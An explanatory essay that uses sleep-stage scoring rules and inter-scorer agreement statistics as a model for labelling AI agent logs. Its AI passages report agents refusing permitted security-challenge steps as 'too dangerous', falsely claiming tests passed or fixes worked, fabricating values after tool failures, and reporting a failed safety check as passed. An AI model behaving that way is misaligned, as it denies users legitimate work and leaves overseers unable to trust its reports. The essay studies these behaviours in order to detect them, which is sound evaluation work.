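# Sleep-stage scoring as a model for labelling AI behaviour from logs

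## What sleep scorers and reviewers of AI logs are each trying to label

In sleep-stage scoring, trained scorers divide a recorded night into 30-second stretches and use a shared rulebook to label each one as awake, one of three depths of ordinary sleep, or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage that people associate with dreaming. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often two scorers give the same stretch the same label. Labelling AI logs is a similar but much newer practice. People who build or test AI agents (language models that use tools and act in a loop with little supervision) read the logs of a run and label what happened, such as the agent refusing the task or claiming to have done something it had not.

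Sleep scoring grew out of hospital and university sleep laboratories, while the labelling of AI logs grew out of software testing and machine-learning evaluation. Log labelling has no common rulebook yet, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that much of the knowledge sits in blog posts and internal reports. Because the two fields developed their methods independently, each lesson from one needs its own check before it is applied to the other.

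### A night in the sleep laboratory

Scorers work from polysomnography, an overnight recording of about eight hours. Three of its signals matter most for identifying sleep stages. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Electrooculography (EOG) tracks eye movement through electrodes beside the eyes, which register a change when an eye turns because there is a small standing voltage between its front and back. Electromyography (EMG) measures muscle tone through electrodes on the chin. According to StatPearls' *EEG Normal Sleep* (2026), EOG helps to separate waking, light sleep and REM sleep, and chin EMG shows the loss of muscle tone that marks REM. Other sensors record heart activity, breathing and blood oxygen. *A Performant Web-Based Visualization, Assessment, and Collaboration Tool for Multidimensional Biosignals* gives the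 recommended minimum for a routine recording as 16 signals.

StatPearls (2026), a medical reference, describes the five stages roughly as follows. In wakefulness (W), the EEG shows fast beta waves while the eyes are open and slower alpha waves once a drowsy person closes them. N1, the lightest sleep, begins when low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity has replaced more than half of the alpha waves, and it makes up about 5% of sleep. N2, which makes up about 45%, is marked by sleep spindles (brief bursts of activity) and K-complexes (single large waves lasting about a second). N3 is deep sleep, with tall, slow delta waves, and some people in this stage sleep through noises louder than 100 decibels. In REM sleep, the brain waves resemble those of waking, but the skeletal muscles go slack, except for the diaphragm and the muscles that move the eyes. N3 and REM each take up about a quarter of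 the night. A sleeper goes through four or five cycles of 90 to 110 minutes, with less deep sleep and longer REM periods as the night goes on.

Scorers divide the recording into 30-second epochs and label each one with the stage that fills more than half of it. An eight-hour recording therefore has 960 labels. Plotted in order, these labels form the hypnogram, a stepped line that lets a doctor see the whole night at a glance. The hypnogram doesn't show when an epoch contains more than one stage, so an epoch with 16 seconds of N2 and 14 of N1 looks the same as one with 30 seconds of N2.

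A panel led by Rechtschaffen and Kales wrote the first widely used sleep-scoring rules in 1968. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) now maintains the scoring manual, which reached its third version in February 2023, according to AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023).

Doctors use the recording to diagnose sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens, and to investigate several other disorders. Some of these show up in the order or content of the stages. People with narcolepsy tend to fall almost directly into REM sleep, and in REM sleep behaviour disorder the muscles don't go slack, so sleepers can act out their dreams. *Polysomnography in Transition* (Leger, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) notes that American and European regulators also want makers of sleeping drugs to test them with polysomnography, and that social security systems typically ask for objective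 evidence of this kind before reimbursing treatment.

### The record of an agent's run

The trace, the full record of one agent's run, is the counterpart of the night's recording. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are what the agent has before it acts: the task, the constraints, the list of available tools, and any standing instructions to the model. Execution is a loop in which the model writes text, often starting with a chain of thought (reasoning it produces before it answers or acts), and then calls a tool, for instance to run a command or open a web page. The result comes back as new text for the model to read, and the loop repeats, from a handful of times to thousands, until the agent finishes or hits a limit. The outputs are the final submission and the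 grade.

System logs add timestamps, error codes, file operations and network requests. The chain of thought is less reliably included, since a log can hold only what the system exposes. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts reasoning as recorded only where the agent's execution explicitly reveals it. Ordinary logs contain no measurements of the model's internals. Someone with access to those internals can save the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can then give a reading of some property, such as whether the network treats a statement as true.

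Traces have no fixed unit like the 30-second epoch in sleep scoring. One step may be a single command and the next a long passage of reasoning, and steps can sit inside other steps when one agent delegates work to another. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling tool that has to translate six different trace formats into one nested list before anyone can start labelling. One of the paper's runs shows why the choice of unit matters. In it, a coordinating agent and its helpers answered a trivia question correctly. A reviewer who labels whole traces would mark the run a success, but one who labels steps would find eight wasted search cycles and a check in which a helper reasoned that a man was a software engineer, then answered "yes" when asked whether he was an actor.

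Reviewers label traces because a score alone reveals little about how the agent got it. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code, or it may have copied the repair from the project's stored history. Low scores can be ambiguous too. Dubois and colleagues had agents attempt 40 computer-security challenges, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few of these refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. To count refusals properly, the reviewers needed a definition of refusal and a rater able to apply it to unfamiliar wording. A written set of such definitions is called a codebook, and each project in this field generally writes its own.

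### What the agent did and what it knew

Suppose an agent reports in its last message that all the tests passed, but the tool record shows that they never ran. A reviewer can compare the message with the record and label the behaviour as "The agent reported a result it never obtained." To label an internal state, such as "The agent knew the report was false", the reviewer also needs evidence of what the model took to be true when it wrote the message.

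Much of the recent work on false reports is limited to behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. In one of its cases, a user reports missing database tables and the agent says it has fixed the problem, although its code discards every database command. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) likewise checks each claim against the agent's own tool records. It also cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes identified.

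The other kind of label appears in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026), which gives the example of an agent that judges a safety check to have failed and reports that it passed. This label depends on what the agent believed, because without that judgment the false report could be an honest mistake. The MASK benchmark asks for the model's belief separately and compares it with what the model states under pressure. An ordinary trace doesn't include that separate question, so the reviewer has to look for evidence of the belief in the chain of thought, or in a probe reading if there is one, and either could mislead.

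*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. Depending on the prompt, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly. The behaviour label is therefore sound in all the fabricated cases, but the label "it knew" is much harder to defend in the many where the input contained no explicit sign of failure. The paper still calls the behaviour dishonesty, a stronger claim than its own explanation seems to support.

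The study of unfaithful work reports starts from sessions in which a user challenges a claim and the agent then concedes that it was wrong or unsupported. The concession is good evidence about the claim but weak evidence about the agent's reasoning when it made the claim, because the challenge may have prompted it to look again. Different reasoning can also lead to identical behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent which considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same final answer as one that never considered it.

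### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labellings give the same result. Validity is how far a label tracks the thing it is supposed to describe. Two reviewers who both write "lied" beside every false report will agree perfectly, and they will be wrong about each agent that was merely mistaken. (Kirgis and colleagues use "validity" for a neighbouring question, whether a benchmark score reflects real capability.)

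Automated raters can agree with themselves while repeating the same bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of paired chatbot answers. Two of them scored at least 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time. These two judges missed that rate by about 12 and 19 percentage points.

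Reliability is the easier of the two to measure, because it needs only a second set of labels. The obvious figure is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would arise even if both labelled at random. Kappa takes it out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, estimates the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label. For example, two reviewers might read 100 traces for false reports and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

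| | Each flags 50 traces | Each flags 10 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first reviewer flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reviewer flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44 |

In the second column, two reviewers who each flagged ten traces at random would still agree on about 82, nearly always because neither had flagged the trace, so agreement on 90 is unimpressive.

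The effect is just as large in real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost every dog passed. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

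The low kappa in the second column of the table reflects real disagreement about which traces to flag. Of the 15 traces that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only five, and these flagged traces are the ones that matter to a reviewer looking for rare misbehaviour. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend looking at agreement on the positive cases separately. Their measure divides the number of cases that both raters flagged by the average number that each flagged, which gives 0.90 for the first column and 0.50 for the second. There is still a case that kappa is unfair to rare labels, since the raters in both columns made the same number of conflicting calls, and an adjusted kappa that assumes evenly balanced labels gives 0.80 for both. Kappa is therefore a poor basis for comparing two studies when the label is common in one and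 rare in the other.

With more than two raters, "agreement" needs a new definition, and the usual choice is Fleiss' kappa, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025) describe in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. Agreement on each case is the number of pairs of raters who chose the same label, divided by the number of possible pairs. If ten scorers label an epoch and seven choose N2 while three choose N1, 24 of the 45 pairs agree (21 on N2 and 3 on N1), which gives 0.53. Observed agreement is the average over all cases. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels given. The two figures then go into the same formula as before.

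Fleiss' version treats all raters as having the same tendency to flag, whereas Cohen's allows each rater a different one. A single unusual rater can affect kappa far more than the choice of formula does. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical panel of five obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. One calls 12 abnormal, while the others call between six and nine. Kappa for the panel is 0.44 by Fleiss' method and 0.45 by the version that allows for individual tendencies. Without that obstetrician, the figures are 0.74 and 0.75.

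## How the sleep rules combine brain, eye and muscle signals

Two scorers can be expected to agree only if they apply the same criteria, and sleep scorers take theirs from the AASM's manual. Version 3, which AASM still lists as the current edition, changed little in the staging of adult sleep. It added a second name for the alpha rhythm, "posterior dominant rhythm", and a note on recognising slow waves, but AASM lists no change to the criterion for any adult stage in its summary of the edition.

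### The criterion for each stage

*Staging by the Book* (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, 2026) translates the manual into a computer program, which makes the order of the checks easy to follow. The program tests each epoch for N3 first, then for W, R, N2 and N1, and stops at the first criterion the epoch meets.

| Order | Stage | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N3 | Slow waves fill at least 20% of the epoch (6 seconds) |
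| 2 | W | Alpha waves, or other signs of waking such as blinks, fill more than half of the epoch |
| 3 | R | Low-amplitude, mixed-frequency EEG, rapid eye movements and low chin muscle tone, with no spindles or K-complexes |
| 4 | N2 | A spindle, or a K-complex that is not part of an arousal, in the first half of this epoch or the second half of the one before |
| 5 | N1 | Low-amplitude, mixed-frequency EEG has replaced alpha waves for more than half of the epoch |

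Low-amplitude, mixed-frequency EEG is the small, irregular activity that remains when a recording shows neither alpha waves nor slow waves. It appears in N1, N2 and R, so scorers need another feature to tell these stages apart.

The stages require very different amounts of evidence. W and N1 depend on what fills most of the epoch. N3 requires only six seconds of slow waves, so an epoch with seven seconds of them is N3 even if the other 23 look like N2. For N2, a single spindle is enough, and a spindle can last little more than half a second. When an epoch meets two criteria, its stage depends on which is checked first. Deep sleep can contain spindles, for example, but the check for N3 comes before the check for N2, so those epochs are scored as N3.

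Some of the criteria also depend on the sleeper. Some people produce no clear alpha waves even with their eyes closed, so a scorer can't use the loss of alpha waves to mark the start of N1. For these people, N1 begins at the earliest of three signs: a slowing of the background EEG, a vertex sharp wave (a brief, pointed wave that is strongest at the top of the head), or slow eye movements. What counts as low muscle tone also varies between people. Hardarson and colleagues' program measures chin EMG across the whole night before it sets a threshold for that person.

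### Labels that depend on neighbouring epochs

Many epochs contain no defining feature, because spindles appear only intermittently during N2 and the eyes can stay still for a while during R. Scorers therefore carry a stage forward until something ends it. *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* reproduces the 2007 wording for R. After a definite R epoch, scorers keep scoring R even without rapid eye movements, as long as the EEG stays low in amplitude and mixed in frequency, no spindles or K-complexes appear, and chin tone remains low. R ends when the sleeper wakes or enters N3, when muscle tone rises and the epoch meets the criterion for N1, or when a spindle or K-complex appears in the first half of an epoch that has no rapid eye movements.

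An arousal, a sudden shift to faster brain activity lasting at least three seconds, can also end a stage. After an arousal in N2, scorers go back to N1 until the next spindle or K-complex. After one in R, they score N1 if they see slow eye movements, but continue scoring R if there are none and chin tone stays low. The AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 2.6* (2020) covers a revision of the manual's rule for arousals that interrupt R, and Version 3 added a rule for arousals just before waking.

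Because stages carry forward, one decision about a few seconds of EEG can change the labels of many epochs. Suppose a sleeper in N2 has a possible arousal and then goes five minutes, or ten epochs, without a spindle or K-complex. A scorer who counts the arousal will label all ten epochs N1, while a scorer who doesn't will label them N2.

*Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* describes a way to mark labels that rest on context. Scorers labelled sleep in five-second stretches. When a stretch of N1, N2 or REM sleep had no feature of its own, they chose the most likely stage from its surroundings and marked the label "without characteristics". W and N3 always needed direct evidence. An ordinary hypnogram has no such mark, so a doctor reading it can't tell which N2 epochs contained a spindle and which were labelled from context.

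A mixed epoch goes to the stage with the largest share, even if that share is half or less. In an example from Leger and colleagues, an epoch with 15 seconds of N2, 10 of N1 and 5 of REM sleep is scored as N2. N3 is an exception, since six seconds of slow waves are enough. If two stages split an epoch evenly, the Sleep Heart Health Study's *Rules for assigning epoch-specific sleep score* give it the preceding epoch's stage, provided that stage is one of the two. Scorers in that study also couldn't join parts of two epochs to make a new one.

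Leger and colleagues object that the manual sets no limit on how many mixed epochs a night may contain. A person whose sleep keeps shifting between stages can therefore end up with a tidy hypnogram. They consider this a particular risk in narcolepsy, where transitions between stages are abnormal.

### One epoch, step by step

Hardarson and colleagues show how the program scored one epoch. Slow waves filled 3.8% of it, or about one second, which is far too little for N3. The program found no alpha waves or other signs of waking, so it ruled out W. Only 22.6% of the epoch met the criteria for R. The program then found one spindle in the first half of the epoch and four in the second half of the previous epoch. Either finding is enough for N2, so it assigned N2 and never tested for N1.

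Suppose the next epoch contains only low-amplitude, mixed-frequency EEG. It is still N2, because nothing has ended the stage. If the epoch after that opens with a four-second arousal and then returns to the same kind of EEG, it becomes N1, even though the two epochs look almost identical for 26 of their 30 seconds. The program handles cases like these in a second pass through the night, after labelling every epoch that meets a criterion outright.

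Across 49 test recordings, the program matched the majority label of ten human scorers in 60.5% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.42. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the features the program fed into the rules. For instance, it lacked a K-complex detector and used rough tests for alpha waves. An experienced reviewer checked 20 epochs, and whenever the reviewer disagreed with the program's label, the program had also misidentified features in the signals. This is weak evidence about the rules themselves, because all 20 epochs came from the one recording the researchers had used to tune the program.

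Part of the difficulty is that the AASM wrote the manual for people. Scorers often have to judge whether evidence for a stage fills most of an epoch, but the manual doesn't specify how to divide that evidence or add it up. If alpha waves come in four-second bursts with one-second gaps, a human scorer may see an epoch full of alpha waves, while a programmer has to decide whether to count the gaps.

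### From paper charts to Version 3

Anthony Kales recalls in *The family business* that he and Allan Rechtschaffen believed sleep research needed standard terms to become a science. Their 1968 rules had six stages: wakefulness, REM sleep and four numbered stages of non-REM sleep. *A transition-constrained discrete hidden Markov model for automatic sleep staging* tabulates the criteria. Stages 3 and 4, the deepest, differed only in the amount of slow activity. Waves slower than two cycles per second and taller than 75 microvolts filled 20% to 50% of an epoch in stage 3 and more than 50% in stage 4.

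Scorers under the 1968 rules used epochs of 20 to 30 seconds. The 30-second epoch suited the equipment of the time, which drew the signals in ink on moving paper. The paper usually moved at 10 millimetres per second, so 30 seconds filled a 30-centimetre page, which scorers treated as one epoch (*sleep staging and respiratory scoring of polysomnograms*). *New and Emerging Approaches to Better Define Sleep Disruption and Its Consequences* attributes page-by-page scoring to these practical limits, not to an understanding of sleep biology. Computers have since replaced the paper, but the AASM task force kept the 30-second epoch when it revised the rules (*The visual scoring of sleep in adults*).

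That revision became the 2007 manual. More than 60 people contributed to it over two years of reviewing evidence, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. Where published studies were lacking, the task forces used a formal procedure to combine the available evidence with expert judgement. Conrad Iber, the manual's editor, told the magazine that some people at public meetings wanted to scrap the new rules and start again, while others wanted to change nothing.

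The 2007 manual merged stages 3 and 4 into N3, which removed the boundary at 50% slow waves. Scorers could no longer disagree about which side of that boundary an epoch fell on, but this alone doesn't show that their overall agreement rose. The manual also abolished the "3-minute rule", under which stage 2 reverted to stage 1 after three minutes without a spindle or K-complex. N2 can now continue for more than three minutes without either if nothing interrupts it.

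The 2007 manual also added frontal electrodes, because K-complexes and slow waves are strongest there. German critics had complained in 1982 that the old rules relied only on electrodes at the centre of the head, and they favoured frontal ones for recognising certain waves. More slow waves should pass the same voltage threshold where the waves are taller, so moving an electrode can change the amount of N3 scored even if the person's sleep is the same.

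*Sleep classification according to AASM and Rechtschaffen & Kales* (2009) tested the combined effect of the rule changes on sleep scoring in 72 people aged 21 to 86. Experienced scorers staged the same nights under both sets of rules. Total sleep time and the time to fall asleep did not depend on the rules, but the time spent in N1 did. A laboratory that compared its patients from before and after the switch could therefore mistake a change in the rules for a change in sleep. A team that revises its codebook halfway through labelling a set of agent traces runs the same risk unless it relabels the earlier ones.

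Later revisions have been more gradual. The AASM released Version 2.0 in 2012, then six updates before Version 3. The most notable changes in Version 3, according to AASM (2023), concerned breathing, heart rhythm and the reporting of daytime sleep tests.

### Why scorers don't take a vote among the signals

The AASM task force recommended six channels for staging: three of EEG, two of EOG and one of chin EMG. Scorers use each signal for particular decisions rather than taking a majority vote across channels, because most of the channels can't distinguish most of the stages. Chin tone, for example, is little help in separating N2 from N3, so a vote from that channel would be close to a guess.

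Even the EEG electrodes have separate roles. *The visual scoring of sleep in adults* reports that alpha waves are strongest at the back of the head, spindles at the centre, and K-complexes and slow waves at the front. A clear spindle at the centre counts even if the other electrodes barely register it.

In most decisions the EEG takes priority. An epoch with at least six seconds of slow waves is N3, regardless of chin muscle tone. Scorers label an epoch N2 if it has a spindle in its first half and no rapid eye movements, even when chin tone is as low as in R. Muscle tone matters when the EEG fits more than one stage, mainly in the choice between N1 and R. If a sleeper has been in R and the EEG hasn't changed, the epoch is still R as long as chin tone stays low and there has been no arousal, even if the eyes are at rest. If tone rises and the epoch meets the criterion for N1, scorers label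 it N1.

A distinct drop in chin tone between N2 and R helps scorers place the start of R. Normal or high tone helps them recognise someone who is awake with open eyes, whose EEG and eye movements can resemble those of R. The program that Hardarson and colleagues built did badly at separating R from N1 and W. It assigned R to 39% of the epochs that most human scorers had labelled N1, and to 35% of those they had labelled W.

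Giving each signal a role can also make a label depend on a single signal that is unreliable in some people. For example, a scorer who required low chin tone would miss some REM sleep in people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, whose muscles stay active during that stage.

### Rules of the same form for an agent's trace

Reviewers of AI logs could give each part of a trace a role in the same way. The trace and rules that follow are an invented example.

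A user asks an agent to fix a function that handles dates and to run the project's tests. The agent edits the function and runs 42 tests. The tool record shows that 41 passed and one, on leap years, failed. In its chain of thought, the agent writes that the leap-year test still fails, perhaps because of an older bug. It makes no further changes and tells the user in its final message that the function now works and that all the tests passed.

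The reviewer goes through four checks in order and stops as soon as one of them settles the label.

| Check | Where the reviewer looks | Label if the reviewer stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent claim that the tests passed? | Final message | If not: no claim to check |
| 2. Did the agent run the tests after its last edit to the code? | Tool record | If not: unsupported report |
| 3. Did any test in that run fail? | Tool record | If not: accurate report |
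| 4. Did the agent mention the failure before it wrote the final message? | Chain of thought | If so: false report, failure noted. If not: false report, no sign that the agent noticed |

In this trace the agent claims success, but one test failed when it ran the tests after its last edit. That is enough for the reviewer to call the report false before reading the chain of thought. The chain of thought mentions the failure, so the final label is "false report, failure noted".

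The chain of thought has a limited role here, much like chin tone in sleep scoring. Reviewers use it to distinguish false reports where the agent noticed the error from those where it didn't, but it can't make a false report accurate. If the log contains no reasoning, the reviewer can still label the report false and leave open whether the agent noticed.

A majority vote among the three records would work less well. The tool record and the chain of thought both indicate a failed test, and only the final message indicates success, so the result is failure by two to one. That is correct about the test, but the reviewer wanted to label the agent's report, which the vote discards. The conflict between the message and the tool record is the misbehaviour the reviewer is looking for, whereas in sleep scoring a conflict between signals makes it harder to choose a stage.

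The vote can also get the test result wrong. Suppose the agent misread the output and wrote in its chain of thought that everything had passed. The vote would then be two to one for success. The reasoning and the message come from the same model, so a single misreading can produce both votes. A reviewer using the four checks would still label the report false, and would add that there was no sign the agent had noticed the failure.

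Some of the context rules carry over. A passing test result can remain valid until the agent edits the code, just as N2 lasts until an event such as an arousal ends it. If the agent passes the tests, makes one more edit and then reports a pass without rerunning them, the earlier result no longer covers the finished code, so the second check gives "unsupported report". A reviewer who looked only at the most recent test result would have called the report accurate.

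The largest-share rule is a worse fit. If an agent takes 60 steps and makes a false claim in one of them, a label based on what fills most of the trace will hide the false claim. Reviewers looking for rare misbehaviour need a rule closer to the one for spindles, where one clear instance is enough.

The last check also establishes less for an agent's log than for sleep. Low muscle tone is part of the AASM's definition of R, so sleep that shows it together with the other features is R by definition. A mention of the failed test is only evidence about what the agent took into account. The agent may have decided that an older bug didn't count and then written "all the tests" carelessly, so the label is only "failure noted", which doesn't imply that the report was a lie.

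## How far trained sleep scorers agree, and where they part

Two trained scorers who label the same night by the AASM's rules usually agree on about four epochs in five. They disagree mostly about N1 and the boundary between N2 and N3, and they disagree more when the sleeper changes stage often. Agreement also depends on where the scorers work, because laboratories tend to score borderline epochs differently.

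### The AASM's scoring test

The AASM runs a monthly test for scorers. According to its *General Instructions*, each round contains 200 epochs from a single recording, and scorers label each epoch for sleep stage, breathing events, limb movements and arousals. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013) covers nine rounds, or 1,800 epochs, in which more than 2,500 scorers made over 3.2 million scoring decisions.

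Rosenberg and Van Hout treated the stage that most scorers chose as the correct one, then measured how often individual scorers matched it. The average was 82.6%. Scorers did best on R, with N2 and W close behind, but matched the majority in only 67.4% of N3 epochs and 63.0% of N1 epochs.

Rosenberg recalls in *Is it time to let go of sleep staging in the clinic* that he supplied the correct answers himself when the test began. Scorers used the feedback button mostly to disagree with him, so he recruited respected colleagues to help. He thought even 82% agreement with the majority was "not great". He and Van Hout wondered whether inexperienced scorers had lowered the figure, but more than 90% of the users had at least three years' experience.

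The most common label from a large group of scorers tends to match an expert panel's more closely than one scorer's label does. In *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset*, Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues (2025) used 57 recordings from the AASM's scoring test. About 6,800 people had labelled each epoch, and a panel of five experts had set the official answer. The most common label matched the panel's in 93.5% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.88. Three experienced technicians who scored the same epochs separately reached kappas of 0.57, 0.69 and 0.80 against the panel. Practice may explain some of the group's success, since people who take the test every month can compare their answers with the panel's and adjust. When a doctor relies on one scorer's hypnogram, its agreement with an expert panel is likely to be closer to the technicians' figures.

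### Agreement stage by stage

*Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 studies of human scorers, some using the 1968 rules and some using the AASM's. Overall kappa was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81. For individual stages, it ranged from 0.24 for N1 to 0.70 for W.

The overall kappa is higher than the kappa for every stage, which is odd. Researchers calculate a stage's kappa by treating all other stages as "not this stage". Within a single set of labels, the overall kappa is a weighted average of these stage kappas, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The likely explanation, given by Leger and colleagues, is that seven of the 11 studies reported overall agreement and the other four reported on single stages. The 0.76 and the 0.24 therefore describe different scorers and different nights.

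In the Sleep Revolution project, a European research programme on sleep apnoea, ten experienced scorers from seven centres in Europe and Australia labelled the same 50 nights of sleep. They all used the same software and followed Version 2.6 of the AASM manual. *Multicentre sleep-stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. An average pair of scorers agreed on 79% of epochs, and all ten agreed on 48%.

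The table compares the stage kappas from the two studies. Its last column gives the Sleep Revolution scorers' lowest and highest totals for each stage, averaged over the 50 nights.

| Stage | Kappa, Lee and colleagues | Kappa, Nikkonen and colleagues | Minutes per night, lowest to highest scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.70 | 0.76 | 39 to 76 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 20 to 60 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 164 to 232 |
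| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 53 to 127 |
| R | 0.69 | 0.86 | 78 to 98 |

Scorers agree least on N1 in both studies. In the Sleep Revolution recordings, all ten scorers chose N1 for only 141 of roughly 48,500 epochs. Those 141 are 4.3% of the epochs that the majority labelled N1, whereas about half the epochs in each other stage were unanimous. One scorer found three times as much N1 as another in the same 50 people.

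N1 is hard to score partly because it has almost no waveform of its own, so scorers rely heavily on the loss of alpha waves. Nikkonen and colleagues note that roughly 10% of people produce no alpha waves. Leger and colleagues point out that this uncertainty also affects the measured time a patient takes to fall asleep, which depends on where the scorer places the start of sleep.

One remedy would be to merge N1 and N2 into a single stage of light sleep, as some automatic scoring programs do. In the Sleep Revolution data, this raised agreement between pairs of scorers from 79% to 84%. Nikkonen and colleagues are cautious about the gain because N2 is much more common than N1, so its epochs may outweigh the difficult ones. Merging the two stages also doesn't resolve disagreements between N1 and W.

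Scorers agree more on N3 than on N1, but the boundary they dispute most often is the one between N2 and N3, because those two stages take up so much of the night. In the Sleep Revolution study, the most common result was unanimous N2, followed by a split between N2 and N3. Such splits matter less for diagnosing sleep apnoea, where doctors mostly need the total sleep time and the division between REM and other sleep. But total sleep time also varied by scorer, from 410 to 447 minutes a night.

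### Where one stage gives way to another

Rosenberg and Van Hout identified three epochs that scorers found especially hard: the last epoch of W before sleep begins, the first epoch of N2 after N1, and the first epoch of R after N2. All three occur where the stage changes, and one doubtful spindle or a small drop in chin tone can decide the label.

The Sleep Revolution results fit this pattern. Kappa tended to be lower for people who changed stage more often (the correlation was moderate). Agreement dropped around transitions, and all ten scorers usually agreed again during long stretches of one stage. Some of the drop is unavoidable with 30-second epochs, because scorers who agree that a sleeper passes from N2 to N3 during an epoch may still disagree about how to label the whole epoch.

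Transitions don't explain all the disagreement. Nikkonen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often people moved between N2 and N3 and the number of epochs on which scorers split between the two stages. The correlation was also weak for W and N1, but considerably stronger for N1 and N2. Support from the AASM test is mixed too. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Interrater agreement between American and Chinese sleep centers*, note that only the change from N2 to R followed the pattern Rosenberg and Van Hout had expected, and that scorers did better at the change from W to N1 than on N1 in general.

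Breathing disorders also make nights harder to score, probably because they cause more stage changes. When breathing stops, the sleeper often has an arousal, which often leads to a change of stage. In the Sleep Revolution study, kappa fell as breathing interruptions and arousals became more frequent. These two correlations and the one with stage transitions largely reflect the same events, so they shouldn't count as three separate causes.

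### Scorers from the same laboratory

In three of the 45 pairs of scorers in the Sleep Revolution study, both scorers worked at the same centre. These pairs had the three highest kappas: 0.78, 0.79 and 0.85. The lowest kappa, 0.58, was between two scorers from different centres.

Those two scorers also found the most and the least N3 in the table, at 127 and 53 minutes a night. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain this, because each scorer's errors would have had to go in the same direction over 50 nights. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that some scorers measure each slow wave and add up the seconds, while others judge the epoch by its overall appearance. Scorers may also differ over slow waves with alpha activity on top, which some count as an arousal and leave out of the total.

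Accreditation may help such habits spread within a laboratory. AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet* requires an accredited network to check its scorers against a reference specialist, either the network's director or another board-certified member of staff. The check covers 200 consecutive epochs from each of three recordings every quarter. If the specialist tends to score close cases as N3, scorers will do better on the check by doing the same.

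In a Korean study, *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026) had three scorers label 30 nights from one university hospital. Kappa was 0.932, and even for N1 it was 0.867, more than twice the Sleep Revolution figure. The scorers each had at least ten years' experience, and they reviewed Version 3 of the manual together beforehand to align their interpretations. They also shared an institutional background and regularly took part in quality programmes. Choi and colleagues accept that this may have raised agreement above what ordinary practice would produce.

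Shared training is an obvious explanation, and a randomised trial gives some idea of its effect. In *External proficiency testing improves inter-scorer reliability of polysomnography scoring*, Ruehland, Rochford and colleagues (2022) assigned 30 experienced scorers from 15 centres to three groups. One group received reports on its performance in an external test, another received the reports plus training to align its methods, and the control group received neither. After six months, kappa for sleep stages had risen from 0.64 to 0.73 with reports alone and from 0.75 to 0.80 with reports and training. The control group hadn't changed, and the weakest scorers improved most.

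Outside feedback brings scorers closer together, but the gains of 0.05 to 0.09 are much smaller than the gap of 0.22 between the Sleep Revolution and Korean studies. Years of working to the same standard could well achieve more than six months of reports. The trial gives little evidence that the training helped, because the group that had it gained less than the group that received only reports. However, the trained group also started higher, which left it less room to improve.

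Working in the same laboratory doesn't guarantee high agreement either. The three technicians in the study by Tripathi and colleagues all came from one university-affiliated sleep laboratory, and the closest pair reached only 0.70. The three Korean scorers agreed less on patients with severe sleep apnoea. Their kappa fell to 0.859 overall and to 0.787 for one pair, while another pair stayed at 0.955. Shared training probably accounts for much of the 0.932, but the choice of scorers and nights must also have mattered.

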